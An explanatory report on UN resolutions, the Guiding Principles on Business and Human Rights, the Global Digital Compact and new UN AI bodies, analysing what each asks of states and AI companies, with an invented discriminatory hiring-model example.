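# United Nations positions on AI governance and human rights

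## What UN resolutions and the Guiding Principles ask of states and companies

Since 2019, several United Nations bodies have taken positions on artificial intelligence (AI) and human rights. They broadly agree that states should govern AI on the basis of human rights, and that companies that build or use it should follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard of business conduct. None of these texts legally binds companies, so much depends on whether a sentence concerns governments or companies, and on whether the diplomats negotiating it agreed on "takes note of" or "calls upon".

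### Who writes the texts and whom they bind

The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopts resolutions that diplomats negotiate. The Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states in Geneva, does the same for human rights. Reports come either from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which writes them at the Council's request, or from independent experts appointed by the Council. Governments do not negotiate the content, so reports can be more specific than resolutions, but they do not commit any government to anything. A compact is a longer political programme that states negotiate and adopt together. The one that matters for AI is the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. It has the legal force of an Assembly resolution.

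General Assembly resolutions have little legal force. Article 10 of the UN Charter allows the Assembly to "make recommendations" to member states and to the Security Council, and the UN's *How Decisions are Made at the UN* concludes that Assembly resolutions do not bind members. *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), from the UN's training institute for diplomats, UNITAR, applies the same rule to other UN bodies, except the Security Council when it acts under Chapter VII of the Charter. In a 1986 legal opinion that UNITAR reprints, the UN's lawyers added that an ordinary resolution does not bind even the states that voted for it, with exceptions for the organisation's own affairs, such as its budget. Companies are not UN members, and a resolution that encourages them to act has no legal effect on them.

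For the UN Secretariat, however, every resolution is a mandate, so when the Human Rights Council requests a study, OHCHR has to produce one. This is one reason UN work on AI has produced reports more readily than changes in company conduct.

### How to read a resolution

A resolution is formally one long sentence. According to the United Nations guide *Drafting Resolutions*, it opens with a preamble of unnumbered clauses, each beginning with a word such as "Recalling" or "Recognizing". Numbered operative paragraphs follow, with present-tense verbs such as "Decides", "Requests" and "Encourages". The preamble gives the reasons, and drafters tolerate some imprecision there. The operative paragraphs contain what the body has decided, asked for or recommended, so a reference to the Guiding Principles counts for less in the preamble than in an operative paragraph.

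The United Nations guide also ranks some of the operative verbs. "Requests" is neutral and typically introduces a task for the Secretary-General. "Calls upon" is stronger, "urges" is stronger still, and "demands", which is rare, is the strongest. "Encourages" is listed but not ranked. In ordinary English it is milder than "calls upon" because it leaves the choice with the person addressed, and it seems sensible to read it that way here. The ranking measures only emphasis, and an Assembly resolution that "demands" something is still a recommendation.

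The United Nations draft of the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI uses "taking note of" before its mention of the Guiding Principles. In a September 2001 decision, *Meaning of the terms “takes note of” and “notes”* (2001), the Assembly reiterated that both are "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". The UN's Legal Counsel had described one complication a few months earlier, in a letter that UNITAR also reprints. If a report proposes a specific course of action that needs the Assembly's decision and fits within existing resources, taking note of the report authorises that action. This does not turn "takes note of" into approval of a standard for business.

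How a resolution was adopted also matters. States adopt a text by consensus when they pass it without a vote, and a single state can prevent this by asking for one. According to the United Nations, about 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. This does not require unanimity, since a state may let a text through and still explain its reservations about particular paragraphs. In a recorded vote, the minutes show how each state voted, and only the yes and no votes count towards the majority. A consensus text has broad backing, but readers have to look for objections in the explanations that delegations gave. Its language is also sometimes vague, because negotiators reach consensus by compromise.

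### How the Guiding Principles deal with companies

Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them. In *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN human rights office (OHCHR) explains that these treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on companies, whose liability depends mostly on national law. A state that has ratified a treaty must protect people from abuse by companies, for instance by setting a minimum working age in law. If the state has no such law or does not enforce it, the treaty gives the victim little legal recourse against the company.

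The UN had tried to close this gap before. Negotiators worked on a draft code of conduct for transnational corporations in the 1970s and 1980s but eventually abandoned it, according to the American Society of International Law's *The Human Rights Council Endorses “Guiding Principles” for Corporations*. In 2005 the UN tried again through John Ruggie, a Harvard professor and the Secretary-General's Special Representative on business and human rights. After six years and 47 consultations and expert meetings, he presented the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which contains 31 principles with a commentary on each. He did not attempt to create new law, and a general clause at the start rules out reading the principles that way.

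On 16 June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles without a vote in *Human rights and transnational corporations and other business enterprises* (2011). The endorsement is in the first operative paragraph, so it is part of what the Council formally decided. The Council also called the Guiding Principles "guidance" and left room for further standards.

The 31 principles fall into three parts.

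**The state's duty to protect.** States must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies. A state is not automatically responsible for abuse by companies, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take such steps. Ruggie left governments to choose their own "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. He did not advise them to make due diligence compulsory for every company. The Guiding Principles mention requiring due diligence by law mainly for companies that the state owns, controls or substantially supports, and even then only "where appropriate".

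The Guiding Principles use "should" for companies' responsibility to respect human rights and "must" for the state's basic duty. Companies should avoid infringing people's rights and should address any harm they are involved in. This responsibility covers all internationally recognised human rights and applies to all companies, whatever their size, sector or ownership. It also goes beyond compliance with national law, so weaker national requirements do not excuse a company from meeting it. To meet it, a company needs a public policy commitment, a human rights due diligence process, and a way to provide remedy.

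States must make sure that victims can obtain an effective remedy through courts or other bodies. Companies should set up or join complaint procedures, which should not prevent victims from going to court. A remedy may be an apology, compensation, restitution or a guarantee that the harm will not recur.

OHCHR maintains that the Guiding Principles are more than voluntary, even though they have no legal force of their own. In the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions about the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014), it argues that many national laws already reflect the responsibility to respect human rights, that business partners can write it into enforceable contracts, and that employees, consumers and investors may turn against a company that ignores it. These points are true, but the pressure comes from statutes, contracts or markets, and a company that faces none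 of them can ignore the principles with few consequences. Human Rights Watch (2011) objected to the Council's endorsement of the principles on similar grounds. It had wanted a mechanism to assess whether companies and governments were applying them, but the Council instead created a working group of five experts to promote them. The group can gather information, visit countries and make recommendations, but it has no power to rule on complaints against companies.

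### The steps of due diligence

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process by which a company identifies, prevents, mitigates and accounts for its effects on human rights. Principle 17 of the Guiding Principles divides it into four steps: assess the effects, act on the findings, track the results and communicate them.

A company should start its assessment by identifying who may be harmed and how. It should draw on human rights expertise and consult the people at risk, or credible substitutes such as independent experts if it cannot reach them. It should carry out the assessment before starting a new activity, before major decisions such as a product launch, and periodically afterwards. One tool is a human rights impact assessment, a study of how a particular product or use affects people's rights. OHCHR warns in its interpretive guide that a single assessment is not enough unless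 the business and its surroundings stay largely the same.

"Risk" here means risk to people, unlike in ordinary corporate risk management. Severity matters more than probability, so a severe harm still counts even if it is unlikely. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The company also may not simply compare the cost of prevention with what it would pay if it were held to account.

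To act on the findings, the company has to make someone responsible for each problem and give that person a budget and enough authority to change the decision that causes it. OHCHR points out that in large companies the people who assess harm are often far removed from those who control the product. If the company cannot address everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms and those that would become irreversible if it delayed.

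Tracking means using numbers and feedback from the people affected to check whether the response worked. Communication has the weakest wording of the four. Companies "should be prepared to" explain publicly how they address their effects, and only those whose operations pose risks of severe harm should report formally. What they publish should be sufficient for outsiders to judge the response, subject to legitimate commercial confidentiality. An AI company could rely heavily on the confidentiality exception.

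What a company has to do about a harm depends on how it was involved. The table lists the three kinds of involvement, with examples from OHCHR's interpretive guide.

| The company's part | Example | Action | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers by race | Stop or prevent the harm | Provide it or cooperate in it |
| It contributes to the harm | An enterprise gives a government data on internet users, and the government uses the data to prosecute dissidents | Stop or prevent the contribution, and use leverage to reduce the harm that remains | Provide it or cooperate in it |
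| It has a direct link to the harm through its operations, products or services | Medical institutions use scans to screen for female foetuses | Use leverage to get the responsible party to prevent or reduce the harm | Not required, though the company may take part |

Leverage is the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. It may come from a contract, from how much of the other party's business the company provides, or from joint pressure with other firms. A company that lacks leverage should try to gain some. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing the harm its departure might do. The Guiding Principles let a company stay for a time in a "crucial" relationship, one that supplies something essential for which no reasonable alternative exists. But the company has to show continuing efforts to reduce the harm and accept the consequences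 of staying.

### An illustration: a hiring model that discriminates

The following case is invented, and this report classifies it using OHCHR's categories. A developer trains a model on a decade of past hiring decisions and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants. The model has learned to give lower scores to applicants with employment gaps, so it rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men. A retail chain uses the scores to discard half of its applications before anyone reads them. The developer runs the model on servers rented from a cloud provider.

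The retail chain causes the harm because it turns the women away, even though it bought the model from somebody else. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a five-expert body that the Council created in 2011, devoted a 2025 report to how the Guiding Principles apply to states and businesses that buy and deploy AI without developing it. Before using the model, the chain should have tested it on its own applicants and consulted people the model was likely to disadvantage. Once it finds the disparity, it should stop the automatic rejections, reconsider the applications it discarded and offer a remedy to the women it wrongly turned down. It should then regularly compare outcomes for men and women and be ready to publish the results.

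The developer's role is harder to classify, but it is better seen as contributing to the harm, since it chose the training data and failed to test for a foreseeable bias, and the Guiding Principles count omissions as a company's own activities. It should correct or withdraw the model, warn every customer that uses it, and take part in the remedy. The bias is in the product, and an employer would reproduce it by following the instructions. This weakens the argument that the developer merely supplied a tool, like a firm whose scanners work as intended but are misused by clinics to screen for female foetuses. Such a firm would be only directly linked to the harm and would not have to provide a remedy.

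If the cloud provider only rents out servers, it is directly linked to the harm through its service. It owes the applicants no remedy, but it should use what leverage it has, for example by enforcing terms of service that prohibit unlawful discrimination or by pressing the developer for a correction. Because it has so many business relationships, it need not examine every customer and may concentrate on the areas of greatest risk, which plausibly include automated hiring. If its engineers had helped to train or adapt the model, the provider would have to consider whether it had contributed to the harm itself.

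The government should enforce its discrimination law against the employer, check whether that law covers developers, and remove obstacles that keep applicants out of court, such as the cost of a claim or the lack of a procedure for group claims. A woman who wants to force any of these companies to act will need to rely on national law, because the Guiding Principles do not give her a right to sue.

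## The General Assembly's resolutions on AI and human rights

The General Assembly has adopted two sets of resolutions that deal with AI and human rights. Resolution 78/265 of March 2024 is about AI alone and is the better known. Resolutions 78/213 of December 2023 and 80/215 of December 2025 cover digital technologies in general, but in them the Assembly comes much closer to asking AI companies for human rights due diligence. (The number before the slash is the Assembly's annual session.)

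### The AI resolution of March 2024

The United States led the work on the General Assembly's AI resolution. The draft of 11 March 2024, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), listed 55 sponsors. The Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days later. By then more than 120 other states were backing it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) lists China among the co-sponsors. According to the summary in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, the US representative told the Assembly that no government or other actor should be able to use AI to undermine peace and human rights.

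The preamble defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, privacy-preserving, responsible, oriented towards sustainable development, and fully respectful of human rights and international law. The Assembly set no test for any of these qualities, so a developer cannot tell from the definition how explainable a model has to be. The definition covers only AI "in the non-military domain", which excludes weapons and military targeting but apparently not policing or border control. It also divides the life cycle into eleven stages, from pre-design through sale and procurement to decommissioning, so it covers the companies that build and sell a system as well as its users.

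Most of the text concerns development. The Assembly first resolves to bridge the digital divides between and within countries, and in paragraph 4 it calls upon states to help developing countries with infrastructure, research funding, training and technology transfer. The strongest verb it addresses to governments is "urges", in paragraph 7, which covers sharing good practice on data governance.

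Paragraph 5 has the firmest language on human rights. The Assembly calls on all states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" to stop using AI systems that are "impossible" to operate in line with international human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights. The paragraph does not mention development or sale, and it gives no examples. A government that runs facial recognition in public squares can argue that lawful operation is not "impossible" because its system would comply if officials used it properly. "Undue risks" is broader, but the resolution leaves it to whoever runs the system to judge which risks are undue.

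Paragraph 6 sets out the practical measures in 17 sub-paragraphs, which the Assembly "encourages" where appropriate and in line with national priorities. They include testing before deployment, channels for users and third parties to report incidents, and analysis of bias in datasets. In sub-paragraph (e), the Assembly encourages impact assessments "as appropriate", together with disclosure of the mechanisms for managing risk. In sub-paragraph (l), it encourages more investment in safeguards for human rights, including risk and impact assessments.

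Provision for redress is weaker. Sub-paragraph (k) lists it as one possible form of human oversight, joined by "or" to the review of automated decisions and "human decision-making alternatives". An employer could therefore do what this clause describes by having a member of staff review the applications a model rejected, without offering anything to the people wrongly turned down.

In the part of paragraph 9 devoted to the private sector, the Assembly "encourages" companies to obey applicable laws and act in line with the Guiding Principles, then turns to competition and fair markets. The mild verb probably reflects the Assembly's lack of authority over companies as much as any reluctance to press them, since the Assembly uses it even for obeying the law, which companies have to do anyway.

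The resolution does not use the term "due diligence". It refers indirectly to the expectation that companies carry it out, by citing the Guiding Principles, and some of the measures in paragraph 6 resemble due diligence steps. But those measures are mainly for governments to promote, and a company that read only the resolution would not learn that it is expected to take these steps itself.

In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a China-led resolution on cooperation in AI capacity-building, again without a vote. It is meant to help developing countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and technology to use AI. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that also appears in paragraph 9 of the AI resolution. This provision concerns how companies are treated in the market and adds no duties toward the people their systems affect.

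### The stronger wording of December 2023

On 19 December 2023, three months before the AI resolution, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution that asked for more, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023). Czechia initiated the text and submitted it with the Maldives, Mexico, the Netherlands and South Africa. Radio Prague International's *Czechia behind UN resolution on human rights and digital technologies* describes it as the first UN resolution to deal comprehensively with human rights and new technologies. Much of it covers the internet, including shutdowns, surveillance, encryption and disinformation, and the main provisions on AI come near the end.

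In paragraph 20(a) the Assembly "calls upon" states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" to conduct human rights due diligence. This includes "regular, comprehensive" human rights impact assessments of AI and other digital technologies throughout their life cycle.

This sentence applies to AI companies if they are among the "other stakeholders", and it is hard to read that phrase in a way that excludes them. Elsewhere in the resolution the Assembly refers to "the private sector and all relevant stakeholders", and the stages it lists in paragraph 20(a) include design, development and sale, which are mostly the work of companies. However, the words "where applicable" weaken the call because they leave unclear whether a particular company has to do anything. A company that would rather not act can argue that the call is meant for others.

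Other paragraphs refer explicitly to companies. In paragraph 7, the Assembly emphasises the importance of due diligence by online platforms on their products, particularly on algorithms and ranking systems that amplify disinformation and hate speech. In paragraph 3(b), it calls upon governments to give companies up-to-date guidance on how to respect human rights, including through due diligence.

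Paragraph 6, the most demanding, calls upon the private sector to build respect for human rights into new technologies and to provide a remedy for abuses that it causes, contributes to or is directly linked to. As worded, it would require the cloud provider in the hiring example to provide a remedy to the rejected applicants, which the Guiding Principles do not. The diplomats probably did not intend to extend the standard, because the preamble follows the Guiding Principles and expects a directly linked company only to try to prevent or mitigate the harm.

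The table compares the two texts on the points that matter most for companies.

| Subject | Resolution 78/213, December 2023 | Resolution 78/265, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | "Calls upon" states and, where applicable, other stakeholders to conduct it (paragraph 20a) | No mention |
| Impact assessments | "Regular, comprehensive" human rights impact assessments, as part of due diligence (20a) | Impact assessments "as appropriate" (6e); more investment in safeguards that include them (6l) |
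| AI that cannot comply with human rights law | "Calls upon" the same addressees to stop using it "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place (20b) | "Calls upon" states and, where applicable, other stakeholders to stop using it, with no such condition (5) |
| Guiding Principles | "Encourages" companies to meet their responsibility in line with them (4) | "Encourages" companies to act in line with them (9) |
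| Remedy | "Calls upon" companies to provide it (6) | One option under human oversight (6k) |
| Next discussion | The Assembly's eightieth session, in 2025 (22) | No date for a return to the subject |

The March 2024 AI resolution is stricter on unlawful systems than resolution 78/213, adopted three months earlier. The 2023 wording amounts to a moratorium, since a user may resume using a system once safeguards are in place, and the AI resolution has no such exception. The Assembly asked for less on due diligence and remedy in 2024, but it did not withdraw its earlier recommendations on either, and the preamble of the AI resolution recalls 78/213.

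The difference probably reflects the two texts' origins. Resolution 78/213 went through the Third Committee, which handles the Assembly's human rights work, and its sponsors wanted a human rights text. The AI resolution went to the plenary under an agenda item on development. Its American sponsors wanted a consensus that included governments more interested in access to technology than in the conduct of the companies selling it.

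### Goals without a process

SC Magazine's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* described the AI resolution's contents as "general baseline goals" and noted that they are non-binding. A more serious criticism is that the Assembly set these goals without creating rules or a process for reaching them.

This is accurate as far as rules are concerned, but the Assembly could at most have written clearer recommendations. For instance, it could have given examples of AI uses that governments should stop, or repeated the call for due diligence that all its members had accepted in December.

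The lack of a follow-up process is harder to excuse. The Assembly can give the UN Secretariat tasks, but it did not ask the Secretary-General to report on which governments had stopped using unlawful systems and which companies were following the Guiding Principles. In paragraph 10 it calls upon UN agencies to report on "progress and challenges", but without a deadline or a common format, and within the resources they already have. The Assembly had a reason to leave new institutions to the Global Digital Compact, then under negotiation, which it looked forward to in paragraph 11. But that does not explain why there is no follow-up on paragraphs 5 and 9, the two that matter most for human rights and companies.

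In the last paragraph of resolution 78/213, the Assembly decided to return to the subject at its eightieth session. That one decision was enough to make governments negotiate the due diligence clause again in 2025.

### The 2025 resolution and the end of consensus

Czechia and Mexico led the new negotiations, with the Maldives, the Netherlands and South Africa again in the core group. The negotiations produced resolution 80/215. In paragraph 24(a), the Assembly calls upon states and, where applicable, other stakeholders to conduct human rights due diligence, including human rights impact assessments, across the life cycle of digital technologies. This largely repeats the 2023 clause and, like that clause, does not make clear which companies it covers.

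Fourteen NGOs, including Access Now, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, welcomed the text in the *Joint civil society statement on outcomes of the UNGA 80 Third Committee*, published by the International Service for Human Rights. They praised the text's "stronger language" on due diligence and impact assessments throughout the AI life cycle, with attention to disability, gender and racial equality. The 2023 text already referred to the life cycle, so the advance on this point is smaller than the praise suggests.

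The provision on surveillance technology is a clearer gain. According to ISHR, the Assembly invites companies to conduct "robust" due diligence on every proposed transfer of such technology, to publish it, and not to export if there is a significant risk that the buyer will use the technology to violate human rights. The 2023 resolution has nothing comparable, and the general clause does not specify when to carry out due diligence, what to do with the results or when to call off a sale. But "invites" is weak wording, and the provision would affect an AI company only if it sold something like facial recognition for police surveillance. The NGOs also wanted the Assembly to take up standards on biometric mass surveillance from Human Rights Council resolutions.

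Unlike its predecessor, the 2025 text went to a vote. The Third Committee, where all member states consider drafts before they go to the plenary, approved it in November 2025 by 169 votes to 3. The United States, Argentina and Paraguay voted against, according to C-Fam, an American advocacy group that opposed the text. C-Fam counts four abstentions, while the 14 NGOs count three. On 18 December the plenary adopted the resolution by 174 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of that meeting, records the chair reading out the totals without naming countries, so it does not show whether the same three governments voted against the resolution.

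Two of the three governments that C-Fam named had changed position. The United States had let the digital technologies text pass without a vote in 2023 and had led the AI resolution in 2024. Argentina had sponsored both the 2023 draft and the AI resolution.

C-Fam also quotes the reasons given by a US diplomat, who objected to "frameworks that undermine state sovereignty and undermine free speech" and pointed out that the US Constitution protects even odious speech. She criticised what she called a "centralized globalized model" of AI regulation, with "broad undefined commitments to international frameworks", and thought it would probably stifle innovation. C-Fam itself goes much further, describing the resolution as giving the Secretary-General and other UN bodies authority over censorship policy for all private companies, which no Assembly resolution can do.

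The objection about speech has some basis in the text. In the 2023 version, the UN General Assembly affirmed that states have a responsibility to counter disinformation and called on platforms to adopt policies against it. It also required any response to comply with human rights law, including the principles of necessity and proportionality, but a government with a strict view of free speech could still object to the aim. The charge of centralisation is weaker, because the 2023 version left legislation to each state and created no international regulator. "Undefined" is a fair description of a phrase such as "undue risks", although the United States had used the same phrase in its own AI resolution. None of the reasons C-Fam quotes is specifically about due diligence.

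The vote was also part of a much wider American break with consensus. On 18 November 2025 the United States asked the Third Committee for votes on several other texts, including one on persons with albinism and another on violence against women migrant workers. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate called them "performative and wasteful" in nearly identical statements. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees* reports that the Assembly adopted 20 other Third Committee texts by recorded vote earlier in the week of the plenary vote. The American vote on digital technologies is therefore weak evidence of a specific objection to human rights standards for AI. The diplomat's remarks are better evidence because they addressed the text's content.

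India voted in favour, but its delegate set out reservations in *Explanation of Position on the resolution “Promotion and protection of human rights”* (Mangalanandan, 2025). India objected to the unequivocal condemnation of internet shutdowns, which Indian law permits in public emergencies and to maintain public order. It also objected to describing digital divides as "racial" and "ethnic". Contrary to the American complaint, India thought the text did too little to hold technology service providers accountable, and it had unsuccessfully proposed language on the misuse of personal data.

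The loss of consensus matters politically, though it did not change the resolution's legal force. Many of the leading AI companies are American, and the United States, the government best placed to require due diligence of them, voted against the resolution that recommends it. Campaigners in Washington can still cite the 2023 resolution, which the United States did not oppose, but the present administration has little reason to feel committed to it.

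Opposition was slightly larger in November 2026, when the Third Committee voted on a Norwegian-led text about human rights defenders and new technologies. The vote was 167 to 4, with 8 abstentions, according to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026). The text concerns unlawful surveillance, technology-facilitated violence, and the repression of activists across borders. ISHR reports that it calls for greater accountability by technology companies as well as states. The text supplements the 2025 resolution without replacing it, because accountability is a looser demand than due diligence and the text is meant to protect a specific group.

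## The advisory body's report, the Global Digital Compact and the bodies they led to

In its March 2024 resolution on AI, the General Assembly left the question of new institutions to the Global Digital Compact. While diplomats negotiated the Compact, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General worked on the same question. The experts put human rights at the centre of their principles but asked little of companies. Governments asked more of companies in the Compact, but the two AI bodies it created have no clear role in following up on that request.

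### The advisory body and its fifth principle

The Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI had 39 members from 33 countries, selected from over 2,000 nominations, according to the UN. They came from government, business and civil society but served in a personal capacity, for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024, three days before the Assembly adopted the Compact. That was too late to change much of the Compact's wording. Any influence the body had probably came through its interim report of December 2023 and its regular briefings of governments.

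The final report records "a majority consensus" among the advisory body's members. They affirm broad agreement with its findings but don't have to endorse every point, and they don't speak for their employers.

The group set out five principles for new international AI institutions. The fifth is that AI governance should be based on the UN Charter, human rights law and other commitments that governments have accepted, such as the Sustainable Development Goals. An institution built on this principle would start from states' existing obligations, without waiting for governments to agree on new ethical values. If it discussed facial recognition, for example, it would ask whether a particular use complies with the law on privacy and discrimination.

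The group looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them, while 118 were party to none. Human rights law was a practical choice of foundation because most of the excluded countries already shared it.

The principle puts binding law next to political goals without ranking them, so a government can cite it to justify putting development ahead of privacy or the reverse. It is also meant for institutions and does not tell companies what to do.

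In the consultations on the interim report, the fifth principle received the strongest support of the five, from companies as well as governments and civil society. Companies had little reason to object to it because it placed no specific obligations on them. Respondents disagreed more about how to implement the principles. Some wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth", while companies often stressed existing regulation and competitive markets.

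### Human rights in the seven recommendations

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI described human rights as a commitment that applies to all seven of its recommendations. Only three mention human rights or rights-based accountability, although the accompanying explanations add more.

| Recommendation | Human rights in the recommendation | Human rights in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel, with an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks | None | Human rights law as a "compass" for deciding which risks matter |
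| 2. Policy dialogue, twice a year | Participants share practices that further "respect, protection and fulfilment of all human rights" | Possible workshops on applying human rights law to new uses of AI |
| 3. Exchange on technical standards | None | Standard-setters neglect human rights, and OHCHR should be involved |
| 4. Network for training and computing resources | Officials learn to govern AI in ways that further human rights | Human rights expertise throughout the network |
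| 5. Global fund for AI | None | None |
| 6. Framework for training data | Common standards for "rights-based accountability" | Safeguards against commercial capture that could undermine rights |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | None | OHCHR among the bodies that could lend staff |

The sixth recommendation draws most heavily on human rights. Common standards on where training data comes from and how developers use it would let outsiders check both. In the hiring example, a record of the training data could have shown that the developer trained its model on a decade of past hiring decisions, and an employer could have asked about bias before buying. But the group thought template contracts and technical arrangements would be enough without binding law, and it did not want the framework to create new data rights.

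The second and fourth recommendations treat human rights as an aim alongside development, which helps set an agenda but does not decide any particular case. The proposal for a scientific panel mentions human rights only in its explanation, so governments can adopt the panel's mandate without including them.

In its third recommendation, the group found that technical standards have no agreed definition of terms such as "fairness", and that standard-setters do not properly integrate human rights. This gap directly affects due diligence, because a company testing a hiring model for discrimination has to choose a measure of fairness. Without an agreed one, it can pick whichever makes its product look best.

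### What the experts asked of companies

The group said that compliance with AI principles "rests on voluntarism", that remedies for harm are largely absent, and that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how others use their technology than most countries acting alone. None of its seven recommendations mentions human rights due diligence or the Guiding Principles, though these problems seem to call for such due diligence. The group mentioned the Guiding Principles in a passage on implementation, as an example of the UN's experience in engaging companies on accountability and remedy, but did not explain how an AI company should apply them.

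Some ideas from its consultations resemble parts of due diligence. One was to make child impact assessments mandatory for AI systems. Another was that technology companies should manage risks to society on an equal footing with other risks, across a product's whole life cycle. Participants also considered voluntary steps, such as labelling deepfakes, insufficient without binding commitments, but the recommendations included none of these ideas.

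The report's most concrete demand on companies is that manufacturers carry out legal and technical reviews of military AI, which it argues states should require through contracts and other means. It makes no equivalent demand of companies that sell software to employers or welfare offices.

The second recommendation includes an exchange of information about AI incidents, but the exchange is voluntary and limited to "significant" incidents that stretched or exceeded state agencies' capacity to respond. A hiring model that wrongly rejects women would be unlikely to qualify, no matter how many women it affected.

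In the group's defence, its task was to propose international institutions, and repeating the Guiding Principles would not have created a new duty because they already applied to AI companies. The harder question was who would check whether companies follow them. For this, the group considered a stronger institution, an international AI agency that could monitor systems capable of causing "grave breaches of human rights", investigate reports of misuse and coordinate remedies after safety incidents.

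The advisory body decided not to recommend the agency for now. Respondents had pointed out that enforcement powers would first need a treaty, and governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. These are good reasons not to create an agency with enforcement powers, but weaker reasons not to ask the proposed AI office, for example, to collect and compare companies' human rights reports, which would need neither a treaty nor much money. The body thought an agency might be justified later if there were uncontrollable systems, systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person or organisation, or signs of "superintelligence". These are all extreme developments, and the list does not include widespread discrimination or surveillance.

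### The Compact's clause on companies

Governments were more direct in the Compact, which they adopted at the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024. In one of its general principles, they based the whole text on international law, including human rights law, and stated that human rights apply online as well as offline.

The Global Digital Compact addresses companies under the third of its five objectives, an open and safe digital space. Governments call on the private sector to apply the Guiding Principles, and on digital technology companies and developers to respect human rights, including through human rights due diligence and impact assessments throughout a technology's life cycle. Companies should also provide access to an effective remedy. Governments themselves commit to establishing safeguards against harm from digital technologies, and they list due diligence as one way to do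 so.

This is clearer than resolution 78/213 of December 2023, in which the Assembly addressed its call for due diligence to states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders". The Compact names technology companies and developers, so a firm that trains or sells AI models cannot plausibly argue that the sentence doesn't apply to it. In the hiring example, the sentence covers the developer and the cloud provider, but probably not the retail chain, which only bought the model. The chain still falls under the general call to apply the Guiding Principles.

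The position of the clause limits its effect. It falls under the third objective, and governments did not repeat the call for due diligence under the fifth, which covers AI. There they committed to promoting transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI, and decided to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The clause still applies to AI companies because they are technology companies, but nothing connects it to the institutions that deal with AI, and the Compact does not require companies to report on their due diligence to anyone.

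The Compact's scope is also narrower than that of the Guiding Principles. In the second revision of the draft resolution on the new AI bodies, the UN General Assembly describes the Compact's commitments as applying "in the non-military domain". If a developer sold the same image-recognition model to a police force and an army, the Compact's call for due diligence would cover only the police contract. The Guiding Principles would cover both contracts because they apply to every sector.

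### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments took almost another year to agree on how the two bodies would work. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The main dispute was about what the Dialogue should lead to. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an account from a civil society project on digital policy, traces how this provision changed between drafts. In the third revision, the Dialogue would have led to a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The fourth revision replaced this with a declaration on "common understandings", which governments would still have negotiated.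 Under the adopted text, the outcome feeds into the planned high-level review of the Compact and further discussions.

Each step made the process less likely to produce new wording on companies. A resolution could have repeated the call for due diligence in an operative paragraph, this time in a text about AI alone. An input to a later review can lead to such wording only if governments take up the subject again when they negotiate the review.

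The preamble of the second revision of the UN General Assembly draft recalls resolution 78/213, the earlier human rights text with the due diligence clause, but this reference gives neither body a task. The third revision added that the resolution does not cover the development or use of AI for military purposes. In the second revision, only the description of the Compact was limited to civilian AI.

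Resolution 79/325 lists human rights among the subjects for the Dialogue, alongside others such as safety, gaps in capacity, and open-source models. The Panel assesses the evidence, and its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so it cannot recommend that companies carry out due diligence. It could still help protect human rights by documenting harms that companies ought to have found in advance, which would make it harder for them to claim that nobody could have foreseen them.

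The Panel and the Dialogue are both more modest than the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had proposed. It wanted two dialogue meetings a year, quarterly research digests from the panel, and an AI office to support the work. Governments scheduled one Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and another for New York in 2027, with the Panel presenting its annual report at each, according to a statement by the Secretary-General published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. CADE notes that the Secretariat has to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates". Having so little money makes the choice of subjects more important, and human rights has to compete with topics that many governments consider more urgent.

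The Assembly appointed the Panel's members in 2026 by 117 votes to two. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, said they would assess AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", which could include effects on human rights.

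Some delegates who spoke at the appointment had other priorities. The UN reported that China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert Russia nominated. The experts don't have to adopt these governments' priorities.

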